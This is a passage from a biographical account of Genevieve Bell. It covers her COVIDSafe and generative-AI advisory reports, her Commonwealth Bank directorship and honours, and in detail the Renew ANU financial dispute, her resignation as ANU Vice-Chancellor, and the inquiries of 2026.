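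By mid-May 5.7 million people had downloaded COVIDSafe, more than a third of Australian adults with smartphones. There was almost no direct evidence about why, so Bell and her co-authors looked at earlier campaigns against skin cancer, a Queensland drive to save water, and the emergency apps people rushed to install during the 2019–20 bushfires. They concluded that people would use COVIDSafe if they thought it protected the community and if they kept control of it, including the power to delete it and its data. Distrust of government, worries about privacy, poor English and unreliable technology would put people off. Research had found that most Australians would share medical information to track disease, but more than 60 per cent worried about the government using their data to make "unfair decisions".

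This was sensible advice, and new data soon supported some of it. *Concerns and misconceptions about the Australian Government's COVIDSafe App* (2020), an online survey published that November, found that people were confused about the app's purpose and concerned about privacy, data storage and whether it worked.

The minister's question, however, assumed that more users would make the app useful. Bell's group warned against promising too much, mentioned problems on iPhones, and wrote that the real measure of success would be the number of infected people officials found and quarantined because of the app. By that measure, COVIDSafe failed almost completely. When the government shut it down in August 2022, the new health minister, Mark Butler, said it had cost more than A$21 million and found two positive cases that manual tracing had missed. Nearly eight million people had downloaded it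 by then, so a lack of willing users was not the main problem.

### The generative AI report of 2023

ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI famous, came out in November 2022. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request. The federal minister for industry and science, Ed Husic, wanted advice on it, and the academies had a report ready by March 2023.

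*Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) addresses two questions from the minister. He asked what opportunities and risks large language models and multimodal foundation models would bring over the next two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies had done about them since ChatGPT appeared. Large language models learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write. Multimodal foundation models learn from several kinds of material, such as text and pictures, and developers can adapt them to many tasks.

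Bell was one of the report's four lead authors, with Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq, though accounts of her career often call her the lead author. The Australian Council of Learned Academies, which brings the country's academies together for joint studies, convened the work with three of its members. *Generative AI* also credits 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers, so nobody can safely attribute a particular judgement in it to Bell.

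The ten-year part of the question was very hard to answer in early 2023. The public had been using ChatGPT for about four months, and Bell, Burgess and colleagues described the technology, and the businesses and services built on it, as "nascent and rapidly evolving". They explained how the systems worked at the time, then considered the risks and opportunities they could foresee from how people were already adopting them.

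That method suits a two-year forecast, since the uses that matter in two years are often visible already. It is much weaker over ten years, because a system that gains a new ability also gains uses that nobody has yet tried. A forecaster in March 2023 could watch people drafting letters and writing code with a chatbot and reasonably expect more of both. But those habits gave little idea of what a much more capable system would do, or how soon one would arrive. There was little alternative to this method, and the paper acknowledged how fast things were changing, but its advice would need regular revision.

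Some of the risks were less speculative. The report warned that a few large companies, most of them American, controlled the resources needed to build these models. It considered Australia fairly strong in robotics and computer vision but weak in language models, a field that was expensive to enter. Companies abroad would therefore make the important design decisions, which was a problem for any government hoping to set the terms on which its citizens used the technology. Bell usually recommended more varied teams, but these would not give a country more computing power.

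The report became public on 1 June 2023, when Husic also released a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI that drew on it. The report helped to start a policy debate, and in 2024 the government proposed compulsory rules for high-risk uses of AI. The government later changed course, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to study the risks.

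### The Commonwealth Bank

In January 2019, the month her first term on the Council began, Bell also joined the board of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank. As an independent non-executive director, she helped oversee the bank's managers but had no part in running it day to day. In the bank's announcement of the appointment, the chairman, Catherine Livingstone, said that Bell had a "thorough understanding of technology in society and business" (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). When Bell joined, a royal commission into misconduct in Australian banking was weeks away from its final report.

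The bank had chosen Bell for her knowledge of technology, but she sat on its pay and staff committee and its board nominations committee. The full board could still consider technology matters, but the bank has not publicly described what she contributed there.

She left the Commonwealth Bank board because of her promotion at ANU. In September 2023, on the day the university named her as its next Vice-Chancellor, the bank's *Board update* (2023) announced that she would retire from the board on 31 October. ANU Reporter's *ANU announces next VC* had also said that she would give up the role. Some biographies end her directorship in September, the month her departure was announced.

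### Honours

Bell's highest public honour is Officer of the Order of Australia (AO), which she received in January 2020. The Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation gives the citation as "for distinguished service to education, particularly to the social sciences and cultural anthropology". The Order is Australia's main system of national honours, and Officer is the second of its four current levels. Anyone can nominate a fellow citizen, and a council reviews nominations and makes recommendations to the Governor-General, who represents the monarch in Australia. Nominations commonly take a year and a half or more to go through, so Bell was probably nominated before the 3A Institute taught its first class, in which case the award can't have been based on the institute's teaching.

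Three of Australia's learned academies have also made Bell a fellow. Existing fellows elect new ones, so a fellowship reflects the opinion of leading people in the field. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) was the first to elect her. Some lists give the year as 2020, but ATSE's *Dist. Professor Genevieve Bell* (2023) gives 2018. In a note from the time of her election, the academy praised her "unparalleled reputation" for work between technology and the social sciences, and her support for diversity and gender equity.

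The year of her humanities fellowship is less certain, as the encyclopedia gives 2021 and some biographies give 2020. The COVIDSafe paper of May 2020 lists her AO and her ATSE fellowship but not the humanities one, which rules out the first months of 2020 and makes 2021 more likely. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia was the last to elect her, in 2024. Its *2023 Symposium Program* (2023), for an event that November, lists her without its fellowship. The engineers of ATSE had elected her six years before the social scientists did, which is a little odd for an anthropologist, though Bell had spent most of her career working among engineers.

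SRI International, a research institute in California, named Bell its first Engelbart Distinguished Fellow in January 2020, although the encyclopedia dates the fellowship to 2019. The fellowship honours people who change how others use and think about technology, and is named after Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse at SRI. In 2024 Bell won the first Margaret Mead Prize in cybernetics. Mead was one of the anthropologists in Bell's history of the field.

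## Vice-Chancellor of ANU and the dispute over Renew ANU, 2024 to 2026

ANU's governing body, the Council, named Bell as the university's thirteenth Vice-Chancellor in September 2023, and she took over from Brian Schmidt on 1 January 2024. The Chancellor, then the former foreign minister Julie Bishop, chairs the Council, and the Vice-Chancellor is a member. Bell wrote in The Canberra Times in 2025 that she had planned to spend her first year "talking and listening to the community". Instead, by August 2024 she was asking the Council to approve the savings programme that became Renew ANU. She resigned in September 2025.

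### The finances she inherited

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits federal bodies such as ANU, gave the fullest account of the university's finances in its June 2026 report on Renew ANU. It traced the trouble to 2018, when the Council adopted Schmidt's plan for a smaller, "human scale" university and agreed to shrink the student body from 20,281 full-time equivalents to 19,204 by 2022. A ten-year campaign to raise A$1 billion in donations was supposed to help cover the lost fees, but ANU (2025) admitted in a report to its regulator that the campaign "never eventuated".

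Australia closed its borders in 2020, and ANU lost 2,380 students in a year, three times the reduction it had planned. It cut spending in 2021, but mainly through temporary measures such as pauses on hiring and travel. Student numbers fell from 2021 to 2024, yet ANU employed 7.4 per cent more academics and 21 per cent more professional staff by the end of that period. A new pay agreement, approved weeks before Bell became Vice-Chancellor, raised salaries by 18 per cent over its term. By October 2023, the Council knew that ANU was not on track to break even by 2026, its target at the time.

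Bell inherited the problem, and even her opponents accepted this. Alison Barnes, national president of the National Tertiary Education Union (NTEU), spoke of the "financial mess" Schmidt had left Bell, according to HR Leader's *ANU staff vote no confidence in leadership*.

### Three ways to measure a deficit

How big the mess was depends on the measure, and ANU used three.

The audited net operating result, which the ANAO checks, is ANU's total income minus its total expenses under Australian accounting standards. The underlying operating result excludes from the audited figure donations, investment income and its associated costs, movements in funds reserved for a specific purpose, and anything ANU considers a one-off, such as an insurance payout. ANU publishes this figure every year, but nobody audits it. The management operating result is a monthly version of the underlying result, without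 the adjustments that staff can make only at the end of the year. ANU uses it for budgets and reports to the Council, but does not publish it or have it audited.

In 2024 ANU had an audited surplus of A$87.1 million. Excluding A$215.0 million of investment income and A$44.5 million of investment costs turns this into a deficit of A$83.4 million. Also excluding donations (A$16.6 million), reserved funds (A$3.2 million) and one-off items (A$41.7 million) brings the underlying deficit to A$144.9 million. The table gives both results in millions of Australian dollars. The figures are the ANAO's, except the underlying result for 2025, which comes from Times Higher Education's *ANU council approved massive savings ‘without evidence of need’* (2026).

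| Year | Audited net result | Underlying result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 316.5 | 48.9 |
| 2020 | −17.7 | −80.7 |
| 2021 | 232.4 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | −139.6 | −117.3 |
| 2023 | 146.6 | −105.2 |
| 2024 | 87.1 | −144.9 |
| 2025 | 116.3 | −29 |

The figures the public heard depended heavily on the measure used. In November 2024 a presenter on ABC Radio Canberra (2024) said that ANU had run up A$400 million in operating deficits between 2020 and 2023. ANU's underlying results for those four years total a deficit of A$301 million, and its audited results a surplus of A$222 million.

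ANU had a decent reason for leaving out investment income. Much of it reflects changes in the value of assets that ANU still holds, which accounted for A$153.4 million of the A$172.9 million fall in 2020. The university also sets aside most of its investment fund for staff pensions and for scholarships and other purposes chosen by donors. But in 2024 it held A$459.7 million in unrestricted investments, so leaving out all investment income makes ANU look poorer than it was. Its adjustments for one-off items are harder to defend, because ANU had no written rules for deciding what counted as one and adjusted for redundancies every year from 2020 to 2024.

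### The case for saving A$250 million

The argument for Renew ANU had four premises: ANU was spending more than it earned, the gap needed closing urgently, closing it would require saving A$250 million a year, and the university could make those savings by January 2026. A smaller or slower programme could have been justified even if the last three were false, but the one the Council approved depended on all four.

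Bell said ANU was overspending by A$2 million a week, equivalent to A$104 million a year. She was right on the underlying measure, which showed a deficit of almost exactly that amount for 2023, but on the audited measure ANU was in surplus. The ANAO found a weakness behind the underlying figures: government grants and student fees had not covered the university's expenses since 2018, and from 2020 the shortfall was usually about a quarter of spending. It also warned against concluding from this that ANU's total revenue was too low. ANU was relying on its investments and other income to pay for its ordinary work, which it could do for some time but perhaps not indefinitely.

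The evidence for urgency was weaker. The ANAO concluded that ANU was "not in immediate financial crisis". ANU's credit rating had stayed at AA+, one step below the top, throughout the years of underlying deficits. Its operating cash never fell below A$300 million, although it had drawn on its investments to maintain that level. The Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), which regulates universities, rated the risk to ANU's financial sustainability as low, though from old data. The auditors were worried that ANU's five-year average surplus had been shrinking since 2020.

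That is a reason to act, but not necessarily within seventeen months. In June 2024 the Council had described the task as a "multi-year journey", and members had discussed testing different scenarios and consulting staff. Neither had happened by 9 August, when Bell presented her proposal. In her Garran Oration three years earlier, she had praised organisations that make time for long conversations and tolerate disagreement. The January 2026 deadline was the old break-even target, which nobody had re-examined.

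The A$250 million figure came from a calculation that managers had shown the Council's finance committee in July. The managers wanted an operating margin of at least 5 per cent, which they believed ANU needed to keep its credit rating. On forecast revenue of A$1.343 billion, that meant a surplus of A$67 million. ANU was expecting a deficit of A$202 million, so it needed an improvement of A$269 million, which the managers rounded to "in the order of $250m". Bell proposed savings of A$200 million, and the Council raised the target to A$250 million at the same meeting.

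Both inputs were doubtful. The rating agency, S&P, considers margins as part of a wider assessment and does not require a fixed one. The Council had also accepted a target margin of 1 to 5 per cent for ANU's recovery period, 2025 to 2029. The 2024 deficit was about A$60 million smaller than forecast. Repeating the calculation with the actual underlying deficit gives A$212 million for a 5 per cent margin, close to Bell's original proposal, and A$158 million for a 1 per cent margin. A Council member told the ANAO that the target was "aspirational".

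Neither Bell's A$200 million savings figure nor the Council's higher one had detailed costings behind it. By December 2024 the consultants Nous and an internal taskforce had identified possible savings of A$133.4 million: A$85.3 million from staffing, against a target of A$100 million, and A$48.1 million from everything else, against a target of A$150 million. The Council kept both the target and the deadline. On 3 October 2025, three weeks after Bell had resigned, it dropped the target and decided to aim for an underlying break-even in 2026 instead.

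By February 2026, ANU reported that Renew ANU was saving A$74.8 million a year in salaries and had cost A$35.9 million, nearly all of it in redundancy payments. Because those payments are one-off, about six months of savings would cover the cost. The underlying deficit fell to A$29 million in 2025, and the audited surplus rose to A$116.3 million. Renew ANU accounts for only part of this improvement, because federal funding also rose by A$48 million that year.

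The Council accepted all three of the ANAO's recommendations, including one for a documented business case before any future restructure. It rejected the finding that it had approved the savings target without understanding the problem, replying that "the scale and trajectory of the problem was clear" by mid-2024. The auditors answered that the Council's papers had not shown the savings to be either necessary or achievable. They added that the poor written record mattered a great deal because 22 members had joined or left between October 2023 and October 2025. The Council's reply reasonably supports the claim that ANU had a serious problem, but it does not explain why the target was A$250 million.

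Bell and the Council therefore share responsibility for that number. Bell brought an uncosted proposal, and the Council, whose job was to question it, increased it by a quarter. The minutes do not record how many members were in favour.

### Pay, Intel and a remark about leaks

Bell announced Renew ANU in October 2024, with a plan to merge seven academic colleges into six. The next month she asked staff to give up a 2.5 per cent pay rise due in December, which would save up to A$15 million. In ANU's *Message from the Vice-Chancellor* (2024), she told them, "This sacrifice will save jobs at ANU", and said she had cut her own salary by 10 per cent. Staff would have lost the rise for good, although some accounts call the proposal a deferral. ANU had deferred a pay rise in 2020. Of the 4,782 who voted, 88 per cent voted against the proposal, according to union figures reported by Bushnell (2024)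 in *ANU staff reject pay sacrifice proposal*. Bell said the savings target would stay the same.

In December the Australian Financial Review reported that Bell had warned senior staff that she would "find you out and hunt you down" if they leaked details of the cuts. It also reported that at least one dean had come under pressure to resign. Bell addressed the remark seven months later in ANU's *VC's update* (2025). She said she had been talking about information security and had thought she was "speaking in jest", but had clearly made some colleagues uncomfortable. She called it "a poor choice of words which I wouldn't use again".

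The same newspaper then revealed that Intel had kept paying Bell after she joined ANU in 2017, including after she became Vice-Chancellor. The university defended her on 10 January 2025. Bishop and Kitchen (2025) wrote in *Statement from Chancellor and Pro-Chancellor on Vice-Chancellor Bell’s former role with Intel* that she had disclosed the role since 2017 under the rules on paid outside work, and that the committee that chose her as Vice-Chancellor had considered it "extensively and positively" before recommending her unanimously. They described the role and the pay as limited, without giving a sum, and said her association with Intel had ended in November 2024.

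Bell's Intel title appeared in most of her biographies, which is a good answer to the charge that she hid the job. It is a less complete answer to questions about her pay, because people who knew that she was an Intel Senior Fellow may have thought the title was honorary. TEQSA's *Notice of Compliance Assessment* (2025) lists among its concerns press reports of a dispute over whether Council members had understood that she was paid. The more basic question is whether the head of a national university should have had a second employer at all, and the Council was not well placed to judge this because it had approved the arrangement.

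In March 2025 the NTEU held a vote of no confidence in Bell and Bishop. More than 800 people took part and over 95 per cent voted against them, according to NTEU's *ANU staff overwhelmingly vote no confidence in leadership* (2025). Only union members could vote, and ANU dismissed the result as a "vehicle for disinformation". But two open letters from staff, in March and May, had several hundred signatures, and several Council members also had doubts. From December 2024 they emailed Bishop and Bell to ask for risk assessments, wider consultation and the reasoning behind the 5 per cent margin.

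TEQSA opened a formal assessment of ANU on 30 June 2025, citing its leadership culture and the Council's oversight of its finances. A few days later a Council member moved to pause Renew ANU. Bishop did not allow a vote, partly because she wanted to know TEQSA's view first. TEQSA replied on 17 July that it had not required ANU to suspend anything, but the Council did not return to the subject in August.

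In its defence, sent to TEQSA on 19 August, ANU argued that the open letters proved that staff "are not afraid to voice concerns". But in its own surveys, the share of staff who felt they could express a contrary opinion without fear of negative consequences fell from 60 per cent in March 2023 to 38 per cent in November 2025. Bell was in charge for most of that period. When she released the report, she said that ANU still had "much work to do in the areas of risk management, governance and culture", according to ANU.

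### The resignation

By then Bell was trying to bring the cuts to a close. In her Canberra Times article she announced an end to new involuntary redundancies and wrote that "not every step has landed as we had intended". She was also holding small meetings with staff, but only 107 people attended the first nine.

In early September five of ANU's six deans wrote to the Council and threatened to quit unless Bell did, according to the Australian Financial Review, as cited in Times Higher Education's *Removal of ANU v-c ‘sets precedent for political meddling’* (2025). Deans run the colleges and would have had to carry out the rest of the restructure, so their letter probably did her more damage than any vote or petition. On 9 September a group of 32 staff, mostly professors, reported almost universal dissatisfaction with the leadership.

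Bell resigned on 11 September 2025. "This was not an easy decision," she wrote in a statement included in *Message from the Chancellor* (Bishop, 2025). She said that putting the university on a solid foundation had been difficult, and that she wanted it to thrive and did not "want to stand in the way of that". The Australian Financial Review reported that the Council had voted the previous evening to end her tenure. Times Higher Education asked ANU whether the vote or the resignation came first, but had received no answer by its deadline. Bell received a total of A$915,000 for the year, including A$424,000 in termination benefits, and gave up A$266,000 in leave allowances. The payments suggest that she and the university agreed on terms, but they do not show which side initiated her departure.

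Her departure also raised concern about politicians' influence over university leadership. David Pocock, an independent senator for Canberra, had accused ANU's leaders of misleading him at a Senate hearing and campaigned against them for months. Bell had responded in *Message from the Vice-Chancellor on governance*, assuring staff that the university "takes governance matters very seriously". The Greens' higher education spokeswoman, Mehreen Faruqi, had called for both Bell and Bishop to go and for the education minister to intervene if necessary. Hilary Winchester, a consultant who had held senior posts at five universities, told Times Higher Education that there was no "clear misconduct" in Bell's case. She feared that it could set a precedent for removing vice-chancellors through political pressure instead of through their councils. Pocock's spokeswoman replied that the senator was speaking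 for hundreds of constituents who had written to him, and that ANU received more federal money than any other university.

Winchester had a point, since a university is not independent if it loses its vice-chancellor whenever a senator objects. But only the Council could dismiss Bell, and it had supported her through nearly a year of hostile headlines and hearings before the deans turned against her. Political pressure certainly made her position worse, but she probably could not have stayed without the deans' support, even if Parliament had taken no interest.

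Bishop, who disputed a separate bullying complaint against her, stayed until May 2026. She resigned the day before the Council met to consider Vivienne Thom's report on how ANU had handled the complaint.

### The 2026 inquiries

When ANU suspended Bell from her professorship in January 2026, she faced three allegations of misconduct. The one that became public was that she had promoted a colleague in the School of Cybernetics to professor against the advice of the university's promotion panel. Jane den Hollander, a former vice-chancellor of Deakin University, investigated the allegations for ANU and found on 25 March that none were substantiated. ANU reinstated Bell the next day.

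The press did not report the suspension until mid-April, three weeks after it had ended, and according to Future Campus, most people on campus did not learn of den Hollander's finding until the following week. Articles written in between, such as Campus Review's *Genevieve Bell suspended over alleged misconduct*, are still online and describe the case as open, although it is closed.

Comcare, the federal work safety regulator, examined how ANU had looked after its staff during Renew ANU. It had received 32 complaints, 11 of them on a form supplied by the union. Future Campus' *ANU Inquire-athon* reports that Comcare recommended reviews of how the university assessed risks to mental health, and found that ANU had breached the legal requirement to hold safety committee meetings at least every three months. These were procedural failures, and fairly modest compared with what the union had alleged.

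In September 2026, after fourteen months, TEQSA found that ANU did not meet several of the standards for registration as a university and imposed conditions that will stay on the public register for three years. Times Higher Education's *Conditions placed on Australian National University registration* (2026) sets out the terms. ANU has nine months to improve its handling of conflicts of interest and the training of Council members. It has two years to complete a programme to strengthen its governance under outside experts, whom TEQSA must approve. The experts will attend most Council meetings for at least a year. The programme must include a plan for financial sustainability and a guarantee that ANU "meaningfully consults" on any future restructure. ANU said it had already begun the work. No other public university in Australia has conditions on its registration.

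The conditions apply to the university, not to Bell, who had left the job a year earlier. The union's local secretary, Lachlan Clohesy, blamed them largely on the "Bishop-Bell regime". Future Campus' *TEQSA Takes The Reins At ANU* was more sympathetic to her. It noted that the campaign against Bell had assumed the university's finances were sound, but that by July 2026 her successors had given up on balancing that year's budget because too few students had enrolled and spending had grown. When the ANAO's report came out, Pocock had called the crisis "manufactured". That went further than the auditors, who found a real problem that ANU had several years to solve.

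Bell is still a distinguished professor at the School of Cybernetics, on leave until January 2027.
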